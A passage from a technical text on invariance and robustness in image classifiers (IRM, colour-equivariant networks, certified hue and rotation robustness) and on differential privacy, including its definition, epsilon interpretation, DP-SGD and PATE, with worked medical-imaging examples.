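Later tests of IRM were mostly unfavourable. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits with either of two ways of splitting the data into environments, while a greyscale baseline "worked perfectly". *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swaps the roles in Colored MNIST, so that colour has the stable relation to the label and shape the unstable one. The problem is mathematically the same for IRM, but IRMv1's failures were easier to see in the swapped version, so its success on the original task seems to depend partly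 on how the network processes shapes and colours. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve the intended invariance, and proposes extending its penalty to artificially varied environments.

Tuning the method probably also requires some idea in advance of which feature is unstable. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original experiment's settings, including a penalty weight λ of about 91,257, came from a random search over 50 trials. A search like this needs a score to rank the trials, and accuracy in the training environments would favour networks that use colour.

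### Networks with colour symmetry built in

Lengyel and colleagues build equivariance into the network. Rotating a colour's red, green and blue values around the grey diagonal, where all three are equal, changes its hue, or position on the colour wheel. A third of a turn swaps the channels, so red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red. The first layer of their network applies each filter in three versions, rotated by zero, one third and two thirds of a turn. The three versions of a red-detecting filter respond to a red stroke with 1, 0, 0 and to a green stroke with 0, 1, 0. Recolouring the picture in this way only changes the order of the responses. Later layers preserve the order, so the network can share what it learns about shapes between colours while keeping the colour information. Taking the largest of the three responses discards the order and makes the network invariant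 to these rotations.

They tested when each property is useful. In one task, the network had to identify both the digit and its colour, which gave 30 labels. The number of training pictures varied widely between labels, but the test had equal numbers of each. The equivariant network reached 91.35%, against 71.59% for a plain network of about the same size. The two networks designed for invariance reached 24.19% and 29.43%. They could not have done much better, because a classifier that ignores colour but recognises every digit must still guess among three colours, which gives 33%.

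The ranking changed in the task where each digit had a typical hue. Once the hues spread by 48° or more, colour no longer helped, and the invariant version beat the equivariant one. Lengyel and colleagues explain that colour then acts as noise that takes up the network's capacity.

On real photographs, training on randomly recoloured pictures also made networks much less sensitive to hue shifts. On a flower dataset, a plain network scored 66.79% on the original test pictures but averaged only 13.41% over many hue shifts. The equivariant network averaged 33.33%, with peaks at the three hue rotations it was built for. With random recolouring during training, the average was 68.44% for the plain network and 73.86% for the equivariant one.

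Saturation and brightness are harder to handle than hue, because they have a lowest and a highest value, while hue is circular. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) treats them as positions on a line and cuts off values beyond the ends. If a pixel's saturation is 0.5, lowering it by 0.75 gives 0, and raising it by the same amount gives 0.75, not the original 0.5. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, instead map each value to an angle on a circle, where every shift can be undone. They measured an average equivariance error of 0.0000047 for saturation, against 0.445 for the earlier method.

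"Perfect" refers to shifts along this circle, in a fixed number of steps. A pixel that passes the highest saturation on the circle starts to lose saturation, which doesn't happen with an ordinary saturation control. The network is exactly equivariant to a transformation that only approximates an ordinary change in saturation. It still helped on ordinary shifts, though less consistently than the paper claims. With saturation lowered by 0.5 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, its best version had an error rate of 40.02%, compared with 35.53% for a plain network trained with AugMix, a standard way of varying the training pictures.

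The results on tissue slides from five hospitals, which prepare and scan their samples differently, are more useful for deciding which invariance to choose. A plain network had an error rate of 28.91%. Equivariance to hue lowered it to 27.53% and equivariance to saturation to 12.11%, but equivariance to hue, saturation and brightness together gave 19.97%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain from saturation equivariance to the uneven distribution of saturation in the dataset. They kept the number of parameters fixed, so every additional symmetry left fewer distinct filters, and an unnecessary one reduced accuracy even though it was a harmless assumption.

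How people measure colour invariance also affects how good a network looks. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine models by their accuracy at each of ten hue angles, and Lengyel and colleagues average over hue shifts. *ColorBench* (2025), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, counts a model as robust on a picture only if it answers correctly for the original and every recoloured copy. This requirement is closer to the specification than an average is. If a model is right on 95% of recoloured copies and its errors are independent, it is right on all ten copies of a picture only about 60% of the time.

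### Certificates for turns and tints

Certificates for colour and geometric changes have one advantage over those for small balls of pixel changes, which is that they involve few parameters. A rotation has only one, the angle, while a ball has as many dimensions as the picture has numbers. A verifier can therefore split the range of angles into short intervals and prove each one separately. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) reports that, for one MNIST network, half-degree intervals raised the certified limit from at most about 1.1° to 46.63°. A search over a grid of angles found the first errors at 48.75°, so the certified limit was close to the true one. For hue shifts on a CIFAR network, the refined method certified shifts up to 77% of the size at which an attack succeeded, compared with less than 1% for a naive bound.

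*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) extends such splitting to brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each verified range still applies to only one image, and verifying a range of hues around that image gives a much weaker guarantee than invariance to all hues.

Any classifier can be made provably invariant to every hue shift by running it on the picture in every possible hue and returning the most common label. A recoloured picture gives the same collection of hues, so the vote is the same. This is randomized smoothing with the noise spread evenly around the colour wheel. Consistent with this, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) finds that certified accuracy under hue shifts doesn't depend on the size of the shift. It does for saturation and brightness, whose ranges have ends.

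Much of the recent work concerns geometry. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present an open-source verifier from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA for small rotations, scalings, shears and shifts of a flat picture. A camera on an aircraft also changes its viewpoint, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses these changes. Earlier formal methods for flat transformations didn't cover them, and other methods needed a three-dimensional map of the scene to handle them.

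Some changes, such as weather or closed eyes, have no formula. For these, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, verify a classifier over the inputs of a generator. Gowal and colleagues had already trained a classifier this way. The proof covers every picture the generator can make within the stated range, but it doesn't cover fog at night, for example, if the generator never learned to draw it.

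### Sixes, traffic lights and skin lesions

For most digits, rotation is irrelevant only up to a certain angle. A 6 turned by 90° one way looks the same as a 9 turned by 90° the other way, at least in a simple typeface. The specification therefore has to start from upright digits and allow only turns of less than 90°, so that the rotated 6s and 9s don't overlap. The same condition applies to small balls, where images with different labels must be more than 2r apart. With this limit, rotation no longer divides the pictures into classes of equivalent ones, because a 6 turned by 60° is an allowed input but turning it by another 60° produces one that isn't.

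A traffic light's colour determines its label. A third of a turn around the colour wheel changes red to green, and a classifier that ignores this change has the same problem as the invariant networks in the task with 30 labels, although on an upright signal of the usual design it could still use the position of the lit lamp. The classifier still needs some colour invariance, because red lamps differ slightly in hue, and dusk and camera settings shift them further. The specification should allow a range of reds and a separate range of greens. Finding the limits of these ranges requires looking at real signals.

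Skin lesions are harder still because their colour matters to the diagnosis, but their colour in a photograph also depends on the lighting. Doctors look at a lesion's colour, and especially at uneven colour, when they judge whether it might be cancer. A warm lamp can produce the same pixel value as a change in the lesion, so no rule about single pixels can tell the two apart. A rule about whole pictures works better because it can compare the lesion with the skin around it. A tint that affects both alike should not change the diagnosis, but a change in the lesion relative to the skin may.

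Skin tone raises a further difficulty. A diagnosis should not depend on it, but repainting the skin in a photograph doesn't show what the same disease would look like on another person, because the lesion's own appearance may change with the skin. What one wants here is counterfactual invariance. Let X(b) be the picture that would have arisen if the factor b, here skin tone, had been different and everything not caused by it had stayed the same. The requirement is

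f(X(b)) = f(X(b′)), for all b and b′.

For coloured digits, X(b) is the repainted digit. For lesions, computing X(b) requires a causal model of how skin tone affects the picture, just as counterfactual fairness requires a causal model for loan applicants. We can't check this model against photographs, because nobody can photograph the same person with different skin. Gowal and colleagues' definition amounts to counterfactual invariance if the generator produces pictures the way the world does, but a generator trained on a biased collection of photographs may not.

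### Too much invariance

A classifier can also ignore changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing the network's hidden activations. It attributes this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the right label but not for using all of it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) argues that training for robustness to small, norm-bounded changes makes the problem worse.

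The most direct test is in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's label but not the correct one. The researchers looked for changes within the ball that do the reverse, altering the correct label but not the network's. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program took training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly to match the original, chose the closest, and moved the original towards it as far as the ball allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

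At an L∞ radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of the digits and the researcher on 88%. These rates are plausible because MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 can fade a stroke from about 1 to 0.6 and raise a new one from about 0 to 0.4.

The researchers ran these pictures through a certified network, whose label is proven to stay correct within radius 0.4 for 87% of the test images. On the program's 100 pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the pictures altered by hand, it matched 12% of the time. The proof correctly shows that the label doesn't change within the ball, but for many of these pictures it should have changed.

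Choosing a smaller radius may not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered pictures than an undefended network did. This is weaker evidence than the broken certificate, because the pictures lie far outside such a ball and no guarantee covered them. The comparison also rests on few pictures, since only about twenty alterations succeeded at radius 0.3. The undefended network agreed with people on just 33% of those, and a network trained for radius 0.3 agreed on none.

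Tramèr and colleagues cite work that found an effect in the opposite direction. In that work, it was hard to find two pictures with different correct labels and nearly the same logits for a robust network, while ordinary networks had many such pairs. They reply that their claim concerns the final label within a limited distance, not the network's internal values, so both findings can be true.

They also tried adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training as a remedy. These changes really are irrelevant, and a network that must ignore them finds it harder to ignore the shape too. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did. Similarly, Gowal and colleagues found that accuracy on faces rose when the training changes were ones that people would also ignore. The damage seems to come from training networks to ignore the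 wrong changes rather than from invariance itself.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always puts pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different ones. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since giving each picture the label of its nearest labelled picture would then always be right. Gowal and colleagues concede a similar limit for generators, which can rarely separate relevant from irrelevant factors cleanly because people can't always tell which changes to a picture should change its label.

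So a person has to choose the changes, and may choose wrongly. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) objects that IRM only checks invariances specified in advance, across environments also fixed in advance. The objection is right about the environments but goes too far about the invariances, because in Colored MNIST nobody tells the method to drop colour. But whoever sorts the data into environments decides which features can vary between them, and so which ones the method can drop.

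For digits, researchers can easily check a proposed set of transformations by applying it to a sample of pictures and asking people to label the results, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If the labels change, the set is too large. People are a good standard here because all of them gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. This check would have ruled out the radius of 0.4 before anyone tried to certify it.

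Asking people to judge altered images doesn't work where they can't see the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an X-ray whose label is the result of a biopsy, and a doctor looking at a digitally altered X-ray can't say what the biopsy would have found. Real repeated measurements are better evidence. Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work that learns from groups of photographs of the same object under different conditions. A clinic could photograph each lesion with several cameras and under several lamps on the same day. Since the lesion is the same in every photograph, any difference in the classifier's labels violates the invariance, and the clinic can detect this without waiting for the biopsy.

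## What differential privacy promises

Suppose a clinic trains a skin-cancer classifier on its patients' photographs and lets outsiders submit pictures to it. Classifiers tend to be more confident about pictures from their training set than about new ones. In a membership inference attack, an outsider who has a photograph of someone's lesion submits it and, if the top probability is unusually high, guesses that the photograph was in the training set. This does harm when membership is secret. If the clinic trained only on patients who had a biopsy, a correct guess reveals that this person had one.

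Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, automated guessing whether a record was in a classifier's training data. They trained a second classifier to recognise how the target's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on other records. An attacker can do this without seeing the target's weights, by submitting records and reading the results. The attack worked against classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and one of the test datasets contained hospital discharge records.

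Even averages can reveal whether a person's data is in a dataset. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes genetic studies that published how common each of many DNA variants was among patients with a disease. Researchers showed that someone who had a person's DNA could use these frequencies to work out whether that person was among the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, then closed public access to such data.

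### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every set S of possible results.

A result here is a trained network, and S could be all the networks that label a certain patient's photograph "cancer" with over 99% confidence. The probabilities come only from random choices during training, since both datasets are fixed. D and D′ can swap places, so adding a record can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1.

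The other parameter, δ, allows for results whose probability changes by more than this factor, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that publishes the complete record of one patient chosen at random from 10,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because any given patient's record affects the result only one time in 10,000. Dwork and Roth therefore call values of δ around one divided by the number of records very dangerous.

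The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that no clinic will ever collect. So a patient with an unusual lesion gets the same protection as everyone else, even though a network is more likely to memorise an unusual picture.

As with the hospital's networks earlier, inspecting one finished classifier can't establish differential privacy, and neither can a membership test that finds no leak. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it would flag about one by chance. A few more flags would not stand out, so the test can miss a leak that affects several people.

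### Why training has to be random

Suppose M is deterministic and gives network a on D and a different network b on a neighbouring dataset D′. Let S contain only a. Then P(M(D) ∈ S) = 1 and P(M(D′) ∈ S) = 0, and the definition requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

No δ below 1 satisfies this, whatever the value of ε.

Every deterministic procedure that learns anything gives different results on some pair of neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. To see why, take any two datasets on which its results differ and turn one into the other by changing one record at a time. The result must change at some step, and the datasets just before and after that step are neighbours. The same argument showed that a classifier whose label never changes within a small ball around any input must be constant. Randomness avoids the problem because the probabilities can shift slightly at every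 step. The random choices must also stay secret, since the procedure is deterministic to someone who knows the random seed.

Survey researchers used this idea long before 2006. In randomised response, which dates from 1965, each person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question first flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of saying "yes" is therefore 3/4 for someone whose true answer is "yes" and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is "no". The ratio is 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. One person's "yes" is only weak evidence of their true answer, but the researcher can still estimate the true share p, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 350 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate for p is 20%.

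When a trusted organisation holds the data, it can add much less noise. One person changes a count by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, however many people the count covers. Dwork and Roth consider using US census data to count how many people have each of 10,000 first names, with ε = 1. With 95% probability, no count is off by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million people. Training a classifier takes many noisy steps instead of one, and loses more accuracy.

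### Reading ε as odds

For δ = 0, there is a simple way to interpret ε. Suppose an observer knows every other record in the training set and wonders whether a certain patient's record is there too. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(result | record in) / P(result | record out) ≤ odds before × e^ε.

An observer who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%.

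The definition also limits the accuracy of membership tests. Let S be the set of results for which a test outputs "in". Then the test's hit rate, the share of members it correctly identifies, is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identifies at most about 2.7% of members. For large ε, this limit exceeds 100%, and a tighter limit comes from applying the definition to the results for which the test outputs "out".

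| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Most members caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the definition permits an observer to become nearly certain that a particular record was in the training data. Whether a real observer can do so depends on the training procedure and the data as well as on ε.

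Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose the reverse calculation, in which the data holder first sets a limit on an observer's odds and then converts it into an ε. For example, a clinic that wants no observer's confidence to rise from 50% to more than 60% needs ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

### Repeated use, groups and later processing

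Two questions to a medical database can reveal private information about one patient, even if each question concerns thousands of people. In Dwork and Roth's example, someone asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. If both answers are exact, the difference between them shows whether X has the trait. Adding random noise to both answers hides this, but someone who could ask both questions a thousand times would average the noise away.

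Under the composition rule, if one procedure has parameters ε₁ and δ₁ and a second, run on the same data, has ε₂ and δ₂, then releasing both results is differentially private with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. The epsilons add because the probability ratios multiply. The rule holds even if someone chooses the second procedure after seeing the first result. Ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 1. A clinic that trains a new classifier on the same patients every month, with ε = 1 each time, reaches a total of 12 within a year. Tighter formulas give lower totals for long sequences when δ is above zero, but the total still grows. People therefore call ε a privacy budget.

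Differential privacy protects groups less than individuals. For k records, ε becomes kε and δ becomes k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. In a dataset with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the guarantee for a family of five weakens to ε = 5 and δ = 0.00027. This matters if an observer knows that the whole family visits the same clinic, because evidence about one member is then evidence about the others. Protection has to weaken as groups grow, because a study's results should change if someone replaced all its cancer patients with healthy teenagers. Differential privacy therefore does little against property inference, which the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes as an attack that infers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients from one town.

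Nothing done later with the trained network can weaken the guarantee, unless someone goes back to the private data. To see why, let g be any function applied to the network, and let T be the set of networks that g sends into S. Then g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T, and the definition already covers T. The guarantee therefore still holds if the clinic publishes the weights and people query, compress or attack the network, even with methods that nobody has invented yet. Brännvall and colleagues note that anyone can copy and examine published weights without limit and that the weights can never be withdrawn, so a guarantee that covers future attacks is much more valuable here than a test against known ones.

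### One record or one person

A value of ε means little without the unit it protects. Suppose the clinic takes 20 photographs of each patient and trains with ε = 0.5, treating each photograph as one record. By the group rule, a patient's 20 photographs are protected only at ε = 10, which allows an observer's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.995%. To protect patients, the clinic has to define neighbouring datasets as differing in all of one patient's photographs, which usually takes more noise. Similarly, a film recommendation system may hide whether someone watched a particular western but not that they love westerns.

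In the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ but different units are not directly comparable. Apple's keyboard suggestions show how much the unit can matter. According to a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*, Apple uses ε = 16 per user per day to learn new words for these suggestions. For someone who contributes every day for 30 days, the group rule gives ε = 480.

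### The smoker and his insurer

A man smokes, and his insurer knows it. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, so the insurer raises his premium. If he took part in the study, did the study violate his privacy?

Under differential privacy it did not, because the premium would have gone up without him. Suppose the study is differentially private with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and has a 99% chance of finding the link if he takes part. The chance that it misses the link is then 1% with him and at most 1.11% without him, so his premium has at least a 98.89% chance of going up even if he doesn't take part. He has almost no reason to refuse, and he may benefit from the finding. In Dwork (2011), it leads the smoker, Mary, to join a programme to stop smoking.

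Dwork and Roth show why no useful study can keep the stronger promise that nobody will learn anything about a participant from it. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that everyone has two left feet. Any decent survey of feet will correct this belief, and so change what the observer thinks about every person, including people who weren't in the survey.

The narrower promise leaves out harms that many people would call a loss of privacy. If a study shows that a private condition is correlated with certain shopping habits, a shop can infer the condition for customers who never took part in any study, and this doesn't violate the definition. Differential privacy is meant to help a person decide whether to contribute their data, not to settle which studies society should allow.

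The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, proposed a similar comparison in its July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. Brännvall and colleagues explain that, under the draft, an inference counts against anonymity only if it relies on the person's own data, and that one way to check is to compare what the data holder would release with and without that person's records.

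### Names, private inputs and deleted records

Removing names from a dataset often fails to protect the people in it. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched medical records without names to public voter lists by sex, birth date and postal code, and identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts. She found that this combination is unique for 87% of the US population. Removing names from the clinic's photographs wouldn't stop membership inference, because the outsider submits a photograph and doesn't need the name. With differential privacy, extra databases don't help an observer much, because matching works about equally well whether or not the person's record was in the data.

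Differential privacy protects the people in the training set, while non-interference, the requirement that an output not depend on the secret part of an input, protects the person whose data the classifier receives at prediction time. A classifier trained with a very small ε may still use a new patient's HIV status and reveal it through its answer, and one that ignores HIV status completely may still have memorised its training photographs.

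Deleting a patient's record from the clinic's database doesn't change a classifier already trained on it. Retraining without the record removes only that record's influence, and only from the new network. Someone who kept the old network can compare the two, much as the two sickle cell questions isolate one patient. Differential privacy limits the influence of every patient's record from the start, but eliminates it only if ε and δ are both zero. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that releases a network after a membership test finds no significant leak, and then receives a person's request for erasure. The test reveals very little about any single person, and if the company has deleted the training data, it can no longer compare training with and without that person's record. They leave open what the law would require of the company.

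### How large ε may be

Small values of ε give similar guarantees. A procedure that fails ε = 0.1 may well satisfy ε = 0.2, which is hardly worse. Failure at a large ε is harder to interpret. Dwork and Roth point out that a procedure can fail even ε = 15 because of a result that almost never occurs, or because it reveals the entire dataset.

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the guarantees do not hold for large ε, and that some applications have used values above 50. This is literally wrong, since the inequality still holds, but e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound too loose to rule out anything that would worry a patient. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes the originators of differential privacy, who share the concern, as saying that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

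Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, replies that privacy risk is hard to estimate with any method, and that complaints about ε drive people to methods with no guarantee. She also argues that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. Suppose people are asked for their favourite emoji from a list of 3,790. Each person reports the true one with 75% probability and otherwise reports one of the others at random. The chance of a true answer is the same as in the coin-flip survey, but ε is about 9.3 instead of 1.1.

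The example works only if the observer starts with no idea which emoji it is. If the observer has already narrowed it down to two and the report names one of them, the odds are over 11,000 to 1 that the report is true. Membership has only two possible answers, so the example offers little reassurance about it. A better defence of large values is that the worst case may be rare in practice, but this has to be shown separately for each training procedure, for example by auditing it with attacks.

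Specialists disagree about which values of the privacy parameter ε are acceptable. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned values from 0.001 to 20. Many recommended at most 4. One said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy", while another accepted up to 20 for data with many features.

NIST's draft took ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. For values between 1 and 20, Near and Darais wrote that some at the upper end had given no meaningful privacy in experiments, though others might still give some, depending on the situation. The final guidelines, SP 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025), arrange the conditions for a meaningful guarantee in a pyramid. In the draft's version, ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, and they depend on correct algorithms, secure storage and careful data collection below. The classifier's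 ε gives no protection if someone steals the clinic's photographs.

NIST hopes the guidelines will help organisations judge sellers' claims, such as a promise that software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise for any ε above zero, and if ε and δ are both zero, the software's results don't depend on the data at all.

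## Training a classifier with differential privacy

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is ordinary training in small steps, each based on a random batch of records, and DP-SGD limits every record's influence at each step. Nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the finished weights, which rules out the simpler method of training normally and adding noise at the end. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point out that noise large enough for the worst case would destroy what the network had learned.

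### One step of DP-SGD

1. Choose a random batch. Each of the N training records enters it with the same small probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
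6. Divide by the expected batch size, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
7. Record how much privacy the step has spent.

Suppose a network has two weights, C is 1, and the batch contains two records with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). Without the first record it would be (0.3, 0.4), so this record shifts the sum by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so adding or removing any record, however unusual, shifts the sum by at most C. Swapping one record for another can shift it by up to 2C. The noise has to be large enough to hide these shifts, so its scale is proportional to C.

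With σ = 4, the noise would swamp the sum of these two gradients. In a batch of 600 records, the clipped gradients can add up to a length of 600 if they all point the same way, so noise of size 4 in each coordinate matters much less. But the noise affects every weight, so in a network with 70,000 weights its total length is about 4 × √70,000, or 1,058, which is still more than the gradients' maximum of 600. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

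A smaller C needs less noise but distorts the sum, because it shrinks long gradients and leaves short ones unchanged. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Some common network components also have to be removed. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each picture's values using averages over the whole batch. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that this mixes information from different pictures, so nobody can bound the effect of a single one.

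### Adding up the privacy spent

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little about the records in its batch. Choosing the batches at random reduces this leakage. If a record has a one in a hundred chance of entering a batch, and no outsider knows which batches it entered, the ε of a single step falls by roughly a factor of a hundred.

Adding up the epsilons of all the steps would still overstate the total, because it assumes that every step reveals as much as it possibly could. Abadi and colleagues instead follow the privacy loss of a result o,

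c(o) = ln [ P(M(D) = o) / P(M(D′) = o) ],

which measures how strongly the result points to D rather than to its neighbour D′. Because of the noise, this loss is high at some steps and negative at others. Their method, the moments accountant, computes

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · c(o))]

for each step and for many positive values of λ, always for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets, and adds up the results. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total loss exceeds ε is at most exp(α(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ gives

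ε = (α(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ,

and one can use whichever λ makes ε smallest.

For example, let q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, with 10,000 training steps. Leaving out a small remainder, the paper's simplified formula for one step is α(λ) = q²λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q)σ²). At λ = 13, the sum over all steps is about 11.5. Adding ln(1/δ), which is also about 11.5, and dividing by λ gives ε = 23/13, or about 1.8. Computing α(λ) numerically lowers this to 1.26, while the best earlier rule gave 9.34 for the same training. Four times as many steps roughly double ε, to 2.55, because ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

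A newer paper can therefore report a smaller ε than an older one only because it uses a tighter accountant, so Mokhtari and colleagues ask researchers to state which accountant they used. Trying several settings and keeping the best network also weakens the privacy guarantee, since the choice depends on the data. The proof also assumes that each batch is an independent random sample, but Abadi and colleagues say that in practice, for efficiency, people shuffle the records and divide them into batches. Strictly speaking, the guarantee then applies to a slightly different procedure from the one that ran.

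### Private voting

PATE, the method of *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), adds noise to votes and doesn't change how networks are trained. The developer divides the private records into separate groups and trains one network, called a teacher, on each group. The teachers vote on labels for some public pictures, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and each picture gets the label with the highest noisy count. A new network, the student, is trained on these labelled pictures, and users can access only the student. Each record belongs to one teacher's group, so it can change at most one vote. If each label has a privacy loss of ε = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a total of 5.8 for 100 labels at δ = 0.00001, compared with 10 by simple addition. *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) proves tighter bounds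 on the privacy loss when a large majority of teachers agree, since one vote can't change the winner then. But PATE needs public pictures of the right kind and enough private records to train many teachers.

### The cost in accuracy

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, without public data. A similar network without privacy reached 98.3%. On CIFAR-10 they reached 67% at ε = 2 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. The CIFAR-10 network relied on convolutional layers already trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset that they treated as public.

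Training from scratch with differential privacy still reduces accuracy considerably. For CIFAR-10 without public data, the best DP-SGD results listed in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) are from 2022 and range from 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 to 81.4% at the loosest private setting. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but it protects only the images, not their labels, which in a medical dataset are the diagnoses. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports 39.2% as the best from-scratch result at ε = 8, and its own method scores slightly lower.

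Accuracy is much higher when the network is first trained on public data. A network that has already learned useful features from public pictures needs only small adjustments, or a new last layer, to fit the private ones. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, report that a network first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% on ImageNet at ε = 1, about as good as the best network trained on ImageNet alone without privacy. Mokhtari and colleagues cite 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network first trained on ImageNet.

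Photographs of frogs and lorries are not sensitive, so Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on two medical datasets: CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs from people with and without diabetic eye disease. They measured AUC, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

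| Dataset | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | None | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CheXpert | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| EyePACS | None | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| EyePACS | ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

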